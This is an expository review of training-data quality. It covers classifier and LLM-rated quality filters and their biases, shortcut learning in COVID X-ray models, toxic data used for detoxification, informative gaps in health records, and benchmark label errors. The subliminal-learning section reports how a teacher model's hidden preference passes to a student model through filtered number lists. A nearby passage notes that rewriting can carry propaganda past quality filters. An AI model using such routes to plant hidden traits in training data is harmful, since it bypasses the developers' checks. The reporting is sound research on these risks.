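Subramanyam and colleagues also describe a broader version, *Q* = exp(−Δ), in which the deficiency Δ can include poor coverage, repetition and synthetic text as well as noise. Coverage could capture A's shortage of children once someone names the target population. The term for repetition grows with the number of passes, so *Q* would change if a developer decided to train for longer. To estimate *Q*, they advise users to choose a trusted sample to represent a *Q* of about 1, weight the deficiencies by importance or by preliminary trials, and check that the result tracks semantic drift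 or performance on the task. A children's hospital and an adult ward that followed these instructions could reasonably get different values of *Q* for the same file.

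## What do quality filters for language model text measure?

Developers of language models rarely try to estimate *Q* for a whole dataset. More often they score each document separately and discard those with low scores, as Li and colleagues did with the quality filter behind DCLM-Baseline. Someone first has to show the scoring program what a good document is, and may have a task in mind when doing so. The score still looks like a measure of intrinsic quality because nobody names a task when the program calculates it.

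### From a reference set to a cut-off

The usual design is a *classifier-based quality filter*. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *The Data-Quality Illusion*, a study from Apple and Oxford, built several of these filters to find out how they work. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a *reference set*, a small collection of documents that the developers consider good. Wikipedia and books are common choices. For DCLM-Baseline, Li and colleagues combined chatbot answers with explanations from a Reddit forum.
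2. Convert each document, from the reference set and from the web, into a list of numbers that represents its content.
3. Train a classifier on equal numbers of reference documents and web documents to tell which collection each one came from.
4. Run the classifier on the web documents and keep the top-scoring share, such as 10%. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the document came from the reference set.

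Ben-David and colleagues used the same kind of classifier to estimate how much a dataset differs from the setting where it will be used. Such a classifier learns whatever separates the two collections, whether or not it relates to quality. Nait Saada and colleagues tried OpenOrca, a collection of text generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as one of their reference sets. Its documents are shorter than typical web pages, so the classifier gave short pages higher scores. This bias disappeared only when the team trained the classifier against web pages of similar length.

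Let *p*_HQ(*x*) be the density of documents like *x* in the reference set, meaning roughly how common they are there, and let *p*_LQ(*x*) be their density in the web collection. (HQ and LQ stand for "high quality" and "low quality".) Because the classifier sees equal numbers from both collections, Bayes' rule gives the score that the best possible classifier would assign:

*s*(*x*) = *p*_HQ(*x*)/(*p*_HQ(*x*) + *p*_LQ(*x*)).

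Now write *r* for the ratio *p*_HQ(*x*)/*p*_LQ(*x*). Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by *p*_LQ(*x*) gives

*s* = *r*/(*r* + 1),

which rises whenever *r* rises. Ranking documents by score is therefore the same as ranking them by *r*. Here are two invented documents:

| | Density in reference set | Density on the web | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document 1 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 20 | 0.95 |
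| Document 2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 5 | 0.83 |

Documents like document 2 are two and a half times as common in the reference set as documents like document 1, but document 1 ranks higher because documents like it are so rare on the web. A high score means that documents of that kind are much more common in the reference set than on the web, even if they are not typical of the reference set.

### FineWeb-Edu

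FineWeb-Edu is a widely used set of filtered web text whose filter has no reference set. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, started from FineWeb, their own collection of 15 trillion tokens from Common Crawl. They had Llama 3, a language model from Meta, rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching schoolchildren. Under their instructions, a page earns its first point for some basic information on an educational topic, its third for being coherent and introducing key concepts from school curricula, and its fifth for being outstanding, easy to follow and free of anything too complex.

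Rating all of FineWeb with such a large model would have cost too much, so Penedo and colleagues trained a much smaller one to imitate the ratings. They kept the pages the smaller model scored 3 or higher, about 1.3 trillion tokens, or less than a tenth of the original. A cut-off of 2 would have kept 5.4 trillion, according to *GneissWeb* (2025). Developers were still training on the stricter version in 2026, as *EngGPT2* (2026) shows.

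To test the result, Penedo and colleagues trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each dataset. Filtering raised the score on MMLU exam questions from 33% to 37% and on ARC science questions from 46% to 57%. These tests resemble the material that scores highly under the instructions.

*SmolLM2* (2025) compared models trained on FineWeb-Edu and on DCLM-Baseline and found that the better dataset depended on the test. FineWeb-Edu gave better results on MMLU, ARC and another set of science questions, while DCLM-Baseline did better on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, and on HellaSwag, which tests how well a model predicts the continuation of an everyday scene. The SmolLM2 team found that a mix of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM-Baseline worked well. Penedo and colleagues had chosen the cut-off of 3 as the best trade-off between knowledge tests and tests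 such as HellaSwag, so their choice of tests partly determined which pages passed the filter.

They also measured how well the models predict text from various sources. The measure is *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely tokens that the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. These are some of the results:

| Text | Trained on FineWeb | Trained on FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
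| Scientific papers | 32.3 | 23.4 |
| Wikipedia on mathematics and logic | 12.7 | 9.9 |
| Wikipedia on arts and entertainment | 13.7 | 19.0 |
| Reddit | 23.8 | 29.9 |
| General web pages | 14.5 | 18.3 |

The two Wikipedia rows are the most informative. Both use text from the same encyclopedia, with the same rules for editors, yet filtering made the model better at one and worse at the other. The likely reason is subject matter, since FineWeb-Edu has a larger share of pages on education and history than FineWeb, and a smaller share on business, entertainment and travel.

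### Content and presentation

Penedo and colleagues tested the small model on 50,000 held-out pages that Llama had rated, and it agreed with Llama's ratings fairly well. But this check uses Llama's ratings as the ground truth. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, gave the same instructions to master's students, three of whom rated each of 100 pages. The students' ratings were on average 0.77 points lower than those from a newer version of Llama. The gap may be smaller for ordinary pages, because the sample came from pages whose scores had changed most in another experiment.

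In that experiment, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the rewrite had an even stronger effect on scores from two similar filters. Depending on the filter, roughly 5% to 7% of the pages passed the cut-off of 3 only after the rewrite. FineWeb-Edu scores rose in all 26 subject areas tested.

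The extra pages were not necessarily mistakes, since Llama was instructed to reward clear, well-organised writing, and a tidy page may be better for teaching. But it was not instructed to check accuracy, so a false claim in tidy prose could still score well. Someone could use the same method to get propaganda into training data.

The filter also gives low scores to some useful pages. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), a study of German web text, reports on a manual inspection of FineWeb-Edu pages at different score levels. Most low-scoring pages had shortcomings in structure or information, but some contained useful information that wasn't written as a lesson.

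### Better test results, worse predictions

Nait Saada and colleagues used five different reference sets to filter RedPajama-V2, a collection of 32 trillion tokens of web text. They trained models with 350 million parameters on the results, always keeping enough text to avoid repeating any during training. They then measured each model's accuracy on ARC-Easy (the easier part of ARC) and its loss when predicting the reference set.

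Accuracy generally rose as the filter became stricter, although with a mathematical reference set it dipped at the strictest setting. With four of the five reference sets, the models got better at predicting the reference set only up to a point, then got worse. They should have kept improving if the filter worked by finding web pages that resemble the reference set. With OpenOrca and with KnowledgePile, a set of scientific blogs and papers, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on unfiltered text. With the fifth reference set, ARC-Easy itself, stricter filtering improved both accuracy and prediction of the reference set.

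The ratio *r* explains this. Importance weighting uses the same ratio to give the data the target's mix. A filter uses *r* only to decide which documents stay. Suppose the web and the reference set contain just three kinds of document:

| | Share of web | Share of reference set | Ratio | Share after keeping top 40% | Share after keeping top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements | 60% | 5% | 0.08 | 0% | 0% |
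| News articles | 30% | 45% | 1.5 | 75% | 0% |
| Tutorials | 10% | 50% | 5 | 25% | 100% |

Keeping the top 40% removes the advertisements and brings the text closer to the reference set. Keeping only the top 10% also removes the news articles, although they make up nearly half of the reference set. A model trained on tutorials alone predicts news poorly, so its average loss on the reference set goes up. It may still do better on a school science test, because tutorials are closer to what that test covers.

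Nait Saada and colleagues describe this as implicitly filtering the reference set. To test this, they divided KnowledgePile into tenths by score. As the filter became stricter, the models steadily improved at predicting the top tenth and became much worse at predicting the bottom tenth. Further training on the top tenth also improved a 1.3-billion-parameter model's ARC-Easy result, while further training on the same number of tokens from the whole of KnowledgePile did not.

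The team also compared filtering with a form of importance weighting. With OpenOrca as the reference set, weighting gave better predictions of OpenOrca but lower accuracy on ARC-Easy. With ARC-Easy as the reference set, weighting did better on both. Matching the reference set closely therefore helps when that set is the task itself, but the filter's distortion can help when the set is only a rough stand-in for the task.

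In a further experiment, they ranked web text with OpenOrca and used the top 20% as a new, much larger reference set. A model trained directly on that set scored 50.1%. They then built a second filter from the new set, and a model trained on the top 1% of web text ranked by that filter scored 53.8%. They conclude that filtered data can be better than the reference set even when the reference set is large enough to train on. But the second model's data also had a much stricter cut-off, which alone may explain some of the gain.

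### A test for clean and dirty text

If a score measures quality independently of use, text with a high score should be cleaner than text with a low score in some general sense. Nait Saada and colleagues propose a test for this, which they call *data-conditioning*. One dataset is better conditioned than another if

loss(trained on clean, tested on dirty) ≤ loss(trained on dirty, tested on dirty).

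Training on the clean data should give better results even on the dirty data. This is possible because real training is imperfect, and a model may learn the language faster from clean examples. With perfect training and plenty of data, no other data would prepare a model for dirty text better than dirty text itself.

The team first tried the test on deliberately damaged text, making versions of RedPajama-V2 with the tokens shuffled in different shares of the documents. On a given version, models trained on less damaged text generally did better than models trained on that version itself. Models trained on text with no shuffled documents were the exception, presumably because a model that has never seen a shuffled document predicts one very badly.

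They then sorted intact web text into bands by filter score, using OpenOrca as the reference set. This time the bands did not fall into a consistent order. Models trained on some of the middle bands predicted the bottom 30% better than a model trained on the bottom 30%, as expected if the lowest scores indicate bad text. But they also predicted the top 5% better than a model trained on the top 5%. By this test, the highest-scoring documents were worse training data than documents with average scores.

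As an explanation, Nait Saada and colleagues propose that the filter's score mostly tracks style and subject. Training on one style gives limited help with another, however well written the training text is. They suggest that the middle bands did well because their text was more diverse.

Blackwell's ordering supports the same conclusion. Under this ordering, a source is at least as useful as a garbled copy of itself for every purpose. The shuffled text is a garbled copy of the original, but one band of intact web text is not a garbled copy of another, so neither band has to be better for every use.

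The models in these experiments had between 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Curves fitted to the results for shuffled text suggest that the ordering would mostly hold in larger models, but that clean data would have an advantage in fewer cases as the amount of training text grows. The team recommends using filters to remove bad text on a large scale, not to select a tiny "golden" subset, and titled the revised version of their paper *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*.

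### Whose writing gets through

A filter that favours certain styles and subjects will also favour the people who write in those styles and about those subjects. Gururangan, Card and colleagues studied this in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), using a copy of the quality filter for GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020). The filter's reference set was Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit. They used it to score 910,000 articles from newspapers at 1,410 American high schools.

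Articles from larger schools and from richer, better-educated and more urban areas got higher scores. Each effect was modest by itself. Doubling local house prices, for example, was associated with a rise of one percentage point in the average score, as was a 17-point rise in the share of adults with degrees. But the effects add up. Suppose one school is in a wholly urban county where half of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000, and another of the same size and type is in a wholly rural county where a fifth have degrees and a typical home costs $200,000. In the fitted model, the first school's average score is about 11 points higher.

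Together, these factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Subject matter had larger effects. Among opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than articles about food. Articles with "I", "we" or "you" scored about five points lower than those without.

Richer schools might simply produce better journalism, so Gururangan and colleagues also compared the filter with other standards of good writing:

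- **Accuracy.** Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets had about the same spread of scores.
- **Examiners' marks.** For 12,100 essays from an English test, the correlation between mark and score was only 0.12. The essay question mattered far more, and essays on advertising got much higher scores than essays on group travel.
- **Literary prizes.** Among books that had won a Pulitzer Prize, poetry and plays scored lower than non-fiction.

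The paper points out that these standards have biases too. Still, it is hard to call a score a general measure of quality if it can't distinguish reliable from unreliable news.

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) extended the work to 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page. They reused the copied GPT-3 filter and changed only its reference set, which shows the effect of that choice. Filters whose reference sets included pages linked from Reddit or Wikipedia gave high scores to news sites. The filter that used only Wikipedia as its reference set gave high scores to sites about research, film and music. When the team discarded the lowest-scoring 10% of all pages, the filter with GPT-3's reference set removed 33% of the pages by home inspectors.

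Lucy and colleagues' results only partly support the earlier finding about social status. Pages by people in less prestigious jobs scored lower, but the relationship was small, and a country's wealth had no significant relationship with its pages' scores. They also expected organisations' pages to score higher than individuals' pages, because organisations can afford editors, but individuals' pages scored higher.

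The evidence on dialect is more consistent. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality on African American Language, the variety of English that many Black Americans use. Thirteen were more likely to remove it than to remove the English associated with white Americans. Two of the three exceptions had Wikipedia in their reference sets, so a formal reference set does not always produce this bias.

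FineWeb-Edu had the smallest share of documents in African American Language, 0.0009%, of the datasets that Deas and colleagues examined. A sample of FineWeb had about 0.03%, more than 30 times as much. Both figures are rough because they come from a detector trained on tweets. When native speakers checked documents it had flagged in another dataset, they found features of the dialect in fewer than half.

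Penedo and colleagues' results show that filtering for educational value made the trained model worse at predicting tweets. Perplexity rose from 247 with FineWeb to 575 with FineWeb-Edu on tweets in language associated with African Americans, and from 99 to 192 on tweets in language associated with white Americans. The first group of tweets started from a much higher perplexity and also had the larger proportional increase.

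### How intrinsic the score is

Two developers with the same classifier, reference set and sample of the web will give a document the same score, whatever they plan to use it for. In that narrow sense the score is intrinsic, like a count of duplicates. But it also depends on what else is in the web sample. Suppose documents like document 1, which scored 0.95, become ten times as common on the web. Their density in the sample rises from 0.001 to 0.01, and document 1's score falls to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.01) = 0.67. It now ranks below document 2, although its text is unchanged.

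The reference set has an even larger influence, because it describes the target by example. Using ARC-Easy as the reference set specifies the task directly, while using Wikipedia specifies a vaguer one, such as writing like an encyclopedia. Nait Saada and colleagues found that no reference set gave the best results on every test. In FineWeb-Edu, the instructions to Llama replace the reference set and explicitly set teaching children as the intended use.

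The cut-off affects how far a quality filter measures intrinsic quality rather than fitness for a particular task. A lenient filter comes close to checking intrinsic quality, because the lowest scores go mostly to faulty pages that hardly any developer would want. A strict filter also has to choose between sound documents, and it does so by subject and style. FineWeb-Edu discards more than nine-tenths of a collection that had already been cleaned several times, so many of its decisions must be choices between sound documents. Those choices suit a company building a tutor for schools, but a company building an assistant for estate agents would lose much of the text it needs, because property is one of the subjects the filter cuts back.

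## When do clean data fail and flawed data help?

Clean data can fail mildly, as when filtered web text leaves out the subject a developer needs. Researchers have documented more serious failures, in which data with no obvious fault produced a useless or tainted model, and also cases in which an obvious fault helped. These reversals have four main causes: the data may come from the wrong population, a misleading shortcut may predict the labels, the defect itself may carry information, or the model may fall short of the ideal user in Blackwell's theorem. For ordinary errors, such reversals are exceptions, because when researchers deliberately corrupt a dataset, the model usually gets worse or stays about the same.

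### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

In 2020, many teams published programs that scored highly at detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built a dataset the same way those teams did in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. The 112,120 images without the disease came from one American hospital, while the 408 images with it came from a public collection of figures from scientific papers and other online sources.

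Even if every label in such a dataset is correct, any consistent difference between the two sources also separates the sick from the healthy. A model could therefore learn to recognise the source, as the imagined heart model did from one machine's electrical hum. In a hospital where all patients go through the same machine, such a model would give everyone the same answer.

DeGrave and colleagues trained neural networks on this dataset and then tested them on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. The networks lost half of their predictive performance, and simpler models showed the same drop. The original networks still showed this drop when the team counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so different definitions of a case are unlikely to explain it.

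To find out what the networks relied on, the team mapped which parts of each image most influenced the answer. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the image's edges or the markers that label the body's left or right side. These markers had a different style in each source. In one test, swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image raised the negative image's predicted odds of COVID-19 about a millionfold. Of 1,000 random patches of the same size, only four raised the odds more. Moving a healthy patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to appear in the positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700.

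The team also trained networks on the Spanish X-rays. These networks did well on Spanish test images and badly on the others, even though the positive and negative training images came from two collections in the same region. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* offers a way to look for such problems in advance, using programs called "detectives" that each respond to one kind of shortcut, such as image sharpness. If a detective can tell the positive images from the negative ones better than chance, the dataset contains that shortcut. The detectives found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset built by computer scientists, but found neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. They would miss any kind of shortcut that nobody had built a detective for.

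A test at a second hospital can miss shortcuts too. DeGrave and colleagues found that patients were positioned differently in positive and negative images, and that the difference was similar in both of their datasets, so a model could exploit it in either. They concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. The problem isn't confined to that disease, and adding more images does not necessarily help, according to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*. More images from the same two sources would only repeat the link between source and label.

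Anyone with a list of the images' sources could find that link without specifying a task, but whether it is a fault depends on the task. The markers would be ideal evidence for a program that sorts an archive by hospital.

### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger failure in 2025, which they named *subliminal learning*. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment, which goes as follows:

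1. Researchers instruct a language model, the *teacher*, to love a particular animal, such as owls.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of random numbers.
3. A filter removes every answer that contains anything other than correctly formatted numbers.
4. A second copy of the original model, the *student*, trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal. They compare its answers with those of a control student, which trained on numbers from a model without the instruction.

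The student often picks up the teacher's preference, even when that preference is for a person. In one case, a student whose teacher had a preference for Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control.

These numbers would pass ordinary quality checks. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's lists from the control lists, and it scored 0.53, where guessing scores 0.50. Ordinary prose can also carry a preference. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that faithful paraphrases transmitted preferences that a keyword search would not detect, even when the text's content opposed them.

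Cloud and colleagues' explanation relies on the teacher and the student starting from the same parameters. It applies to a teacher that acquired its preference through extra training. In simplified form, let the shared starting parameters be *θ*, and let the teacher's be *θ* + Δ, where Δ is the small change that made it love owls. Let *J* be the table of how much each output changes with each parameter. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. A training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's changes the student's parameters by about *ηJ*ᵀ*J*Δ, where *η* is the learning rate. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

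Δ · *ηJ*ᵀ*J*Δ = *η*‖*J*Δ‖² ≥ 0.

A squared length cannot be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, even if the input is a list of numbers. If the student has different starting parameters, its *J* is different and the guarantee no longer holds.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested whether the shared start is necessary. They used small models from two families, Pythia and OLMo, that shared only some parts of their history. The table shows the results for Pythia models trained on lists of numbers. The second column gives the share of students that named the target animal with a higher probability than any control student did. The third gives the typical gain among those students.

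| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting parameters, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the training data, but not starting parameters | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Even the results in the last row were well beyond chance, and some preferences passed between models with different architectures, so teacher and student do not need to share starting parameters. Sharing them still made the effect much stronger among the Pythia models, but made no clear difference by itself among the OLMo models. OLMo students that shared only starting parameters with their teacher had a median gain of 2.1 points, against 2.5 for those that shared neither starting parameters nor training text. Students from the same model as the teacher gained 9.6.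 When students learned from the teacher's full set of probabilities for each next token, those from the same model as the teacher had no consistent advantage.

Researchers still disagree about other conditions. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trace the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves computation by adjusting a small add-on to the model instead of all its parameters. The preference for cats transferred best with a small add-on and the preference for eagles with a larger one, but neither transferred when the team trained all the parameters. Tang and colleagues did get a transfer when training all the parameters, though in a much smaller model. The wording around the question also matters. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student named wolves in about 50% of its answers when the question came with the same opening instruction as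 in training, but in only 13% without that instruction, compared with 9% for the untrained model.

Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in Ministral, one of their three models. The same file of numbers can change one model and leave another as it was, so nobody can certify the file as harmless by examining it. An ideal user would at most infer that whoever or whatever wrote the numbers liked owls, and would have no reason to start liking owls too.

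### Toxic text that made toxicity easier to remove

Many developers remove insults and hate speech from text before pretraining. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested the effect of keeping some of it. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small language model, on a fixed amount of C4, the cleaned-up web text also used in the DataComp-LM comparison. To this they added posts from 4chan, an online forum notorious for abuse, in steps from 0% to 25%.

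They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was a prompt that asked for respectful answers. Another was *steering*, which finds the direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the activity the other way while the model writes. A third was DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. An automatic tool rated the toxicity of the models' output from 0 to 100. The table also gives the loss on ordinary web text, which shows how much each treatment damaged the model's general ability.

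| Treatment | Toxicity, C4 only | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, C4 only | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.12 | 29.07 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the model trained on a mix of clean data and 4chan posts was more toxic than the model trained only on clean data, as expected. With any of the treatments, the mixed model was less toxic. Strong steering brought its toxicity down to 2.63 but also did more damage to the model. A fairer comparison is between the mixed model with weak steering and the clean model with strong steering. The mixed model was less toxic (16.25 against 19.82) and had a lower loss (2.65 against 2.88).

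The proposed explanation is that a model has to fit more concepts into its internal space than the space has dimensions, so concepts share directions. Li, Chen and colleagues define the *entanglement* of concept *i* as

max over *j* ≠ *i* of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|,

where each *v* is an arrow of length 1 that gives a concept's direction. If the arrow for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the arrow for, say, medical terms, then pushing the model one unit away from toxicity also pushes it 0.8 units away from medical terms. With an overlap of 0.2, the side effect is a quarter as large.

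In a toy model with 12 concepts and four dimensions, rare concepts were more entangled than common ones, and adding more examples of them sharply reduced their entanglement. The evidence from the language model is less direct. Simple classifiers recognised toxic text slightly better when they used the internal activity of the model trained with 25% 4chan data rather than that of the C4-only model. The mixed models also trained on more text in total, but their loss on ordinary text was no lower, so the extra volume probably doesn't explain the result.

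With steering, toxicity was lowest at about 10% 4chan data and rose beyond that. The added posts barely helped when the model was instead trained further on examples of good answers, another common treatment (37.62 against 39.27). These results come from one small model and one kind of bad text. A developer who planned to release the model untreated would be better off with C4 alone, so whether the 4chan posts help depends on what happens to the model after pretraining.

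### Missing tests that predict survival

Gaps in hospital records often reflect decisions. A missing blood test, for example, usually means that no doctor thought the patient needed one. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied how much such decisions reveal, using the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. After adjusting for age, sex and race, they found that the mere presence of a laboratory test in a patient's record was associated with whether the patient was alive three years later for 233 of 272 types of test (86%). Patients who had the test were more likely to die for 211 of these types, and more likely to survive for the other 22, which included tests typical of routine check-ups.

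They then compared the result of a test with its timing, meaning the hour, the day of the week and the time since the previous test of the same type. Timing predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of 174 tests. The white blood cell count shows why:

| White blood cell count | Alive after three years |
|---|---|
| Normal, test at 4 am | 85.4% |
| Abnormally low, test at 4 pm | 93.0% |
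| Abnormally high, test at 4 pm | 91.4% |

The patients doctors see in the middle of the night are mostly very sick, so a test at 4 am is a bad sign even when its result is good.

Only 34% of the patients had a white blood cell count that year. Their survival rate was 92.9%, and the published totals imply a rate of about 96% for the rest. Filling the gaps with the average count would raise completeness to 100%, but it would make untested patients look like tested patients with normal results, and a model could no longer distinguish the two groups. The METRIC framework has a dimension for informative gaps like these. A team can preserve the information by filling the gaps and adding a column that records whether anyone ordered the test, since the column makes it possible to remove the filled values later.

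Deleting incomplete records can be worse than filling them in. *Biases in Race and Ethnicity Introduced by Filtering Electronic Health Records* (Acitores Cortina, Fatapour and colleagues, 2025) reports that keeping only patients with "complete data" skews the racial and ethnic make-up of the remaining sample.

But the hour of a blood test, like the marker on an X-ray, predicts the outcome because of how a hospital works, without affecting the patient's health. In a ward that takes blood from every patient at 4 am, the hour would no longer predict the outcome, and a model that relied on it would raise false alarms. Agniel and colleagues point out that testing habits vary between countries and change over time, and their own records date from 2001 to 2006. The same gap in the records can therefore help a model make predictions in the hospital that produced it but mislead the model in another.

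### Corrupting data in controlled steps

Individual cases show that reversals happen, but a general picture requires experiments on many datasets and models. Budach, Feuerpfeil and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance*, took nine datasets and 15 common algorithms and introduced one type of defect at a time, in steps of 10%. They covered three tasks. *Classification* assigns a record to a class, *regression* predicts a number such as a house price, and *clustering* groups similar records without using labels. They ran each combination five times and summed up the effects as follows:

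| Defect | Classification | Regression | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | High | High | High |
| Wrong feature values | High | High | High |
| Wrong labels | High | High | Low |
| Unequal classes | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Duplicates | Low | Moderate | Low |
| Several names for one value | Low | Low | Low |

"High" describes the effect over the whole range, and the first few steps often had little effect. With up to 20% of the training labels wrong, most classifiers lost no more than 10% of their score, because Budach and colleagues chose the wrong labels at random. If one label in five is wrong, four in five abnormal heart traces still carry the label "abnormal", and a model that follows the majority learns the right answer. With two classes and half of the labels wrong, no majority remains, and at about that point the classifiers became worse than guessing in proportion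 to the size of each class. Errors that fall mainly on one rare condition, as in the imagined case of dataset B, do not cancel out and could do serious damage at a much lower rate.

Duplicates mattered little because copying records evenly does not change the proportions a model learns from. The exception was a credit dataset with only 1,000 records, where a few copies gave individual customers too much weight. One small neural network performed worse on that dataset with just 5% pollution.

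In the experiments, flawed training data also worked better than clean data when the clean data represented the wrong population. Budach and colleagues trained some models on complete records and others on records with gaps, then tested both on records with gaps. The models trained on complete records generally did worse. Their training data had not included the placeholder for a missing value (for instance, an age of −1), and the linear models in particular treated it as a real and extreme number. If a clinic's own records have gaps, training data with similar gaps match them better than perfect data do.

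A few algorithms improved when the data got worse. One clustering method groups records by how densely they are packed, and duplicates helped it by making the groups denser. Another assumes that the data follow bell curves, and a little random noise made the data fit that assumption better. These gains came from quirks of the particular algorithms, and an ideal user would gain nothing from either change.

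### Cleaning real errors

Researchers who inject errors into a dataset know exactly which values are wrong. *Model-Aware Data Cleaning for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) injects errors for this reason, because naturally dirty data have no reliable record of which cells are corrupt. The disadvantage is that real errors are rarely random. In *CleanML*, Li, Rao and colleagues (2019) argue that deleting values at random can make the effect of cleaning look larger or smaller than it is. They instead collected 14 datasets with real errors, cleaned them with automatic tools and trained seven kinds of classifier on the results. They repeated each comparison with different training and test splits, and recorded whether cleaning had a positive, a negative or no significant effect.

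In Budach and colleagues' summary, correcting wrong labels and dealing with missing values was more likely to help, while removing duplicates and inconsistent names was more likely to make little difference. The two studies agree on this ranking despite using opposite methods, which makes it more credible. However, the evidence on real label errors is thin because only one dataset in *CleanML* had any, and the team injected errors into four others.

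More recent work fits the same pattern. *How Data Quality Affects Machine Learning Models for Credit Risk Assessment* (2025) tested a range of models trained on mislabelled data and found that none did better than its counterpart trained on clean data.

Cleaning can do harm when a dataset has few errors. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) studied measurements of materials that software had extracted from scientific papers. When 15% of the values were wrong, a combination of cleaning methods brought the model's error to within about 3% of what it would have been with no wrong values. But when the researchers ran their cleaner on data without errors, it still flagged 4.5% of the records, and removing these raised the model's error from 0.132 to 0.139. The flags were also less accurate when errors were rarer, with 55% correct when 5% of the values were wrong, compared with 85% when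 15% were wrong. The researchers therefore recommend using the model-based part of the cleaner to decide which records to recheck, rather than to delete values automatically.

### How common the reversals are

The four causes call for different checks, most of which someone can do before the model goes into use:

| Cause | Example | A check that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong population | Complete training records, incomplete records in the clinic | Compare the data with a sample from the place of use |
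| Misleading shortcut | Hospital markers on X-rays | Test on patients whose source says nothing about their diagnosis |
| Information in the defect | Blood tests that nobody ordered | See whether the gaps predict the outcome before filling them |
| Learner that is not ideal | A taste for owls passed on through numbers | Train the intended model and compare it with a control |

The toxic posts belong partly in the third row and partly in the fourth. They contained examples of what the model later had to avoid, and the model needed many of them because its internal space was limited.

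None of these studies took a random sample of real projects, so the percentage of datasets that behave in these ways is unknown. The evidence is fairly consistent that random errors in tables seldom help classification or regression, and the exceptions are mostly small. Harmless errors also seem to be more common than helpful ones. Budach and colleagues cite a finding by Neutatz and colleagues that most current benchmark datasets contain few real errors, and that these errors have little effect on the models even without cleaning.

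The controlled experiments reveal much less about the other causes. Budach and colleagues randomly split each dataset into training and test records, so both parts came from the same population and contained the same shortcuts. They also removed values completely at random, so the gaps could not carry information. This design could not have produced the failure of the X-ray models or the result from the Boston hospitals. The low rate of reversals in such experiments is a good reason to correct wrong labels, but not to expect that a clean dataset will work in a new hospital.

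## Does the distinction hold for test sets?

Random label errors often do little harm in training data, but in a test the grader marks each answer separately, so every wrong label affects the score. Suppose a children's hospital tests two models on recordings held back from dataset B, in which 6% of the labels are wrong. A model that diagnoses every child correctly would score 94%, while one that has learned to repeat the clinic's mistakes could score 100%, which would lead the hospital to buy the less accurate model.

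The distinction between intrinsic quality and fitness holds for test sets, but fitness takes a different form. A test set is fit if its score supports the claim people want to base on it, such as "this model can reason" or "this model will work in our hospital". A test can also be faulty only in relation to one model. Developers use test scores to choose both training data and models, so a bad test can lead them to choose either one badly.

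### Errors in ten well-known test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used *benchmarks*, which are public tests for comparing models. Checking every label by hand would have cost too much, so they used a method called *confident learning* to decide where to look:

1. A model estimates the probability of each possible label for every test item, without having trained on that item.
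2. From these probabilities, a program estimates how often each true class carries each wrong label, and so how many errors there are in total.
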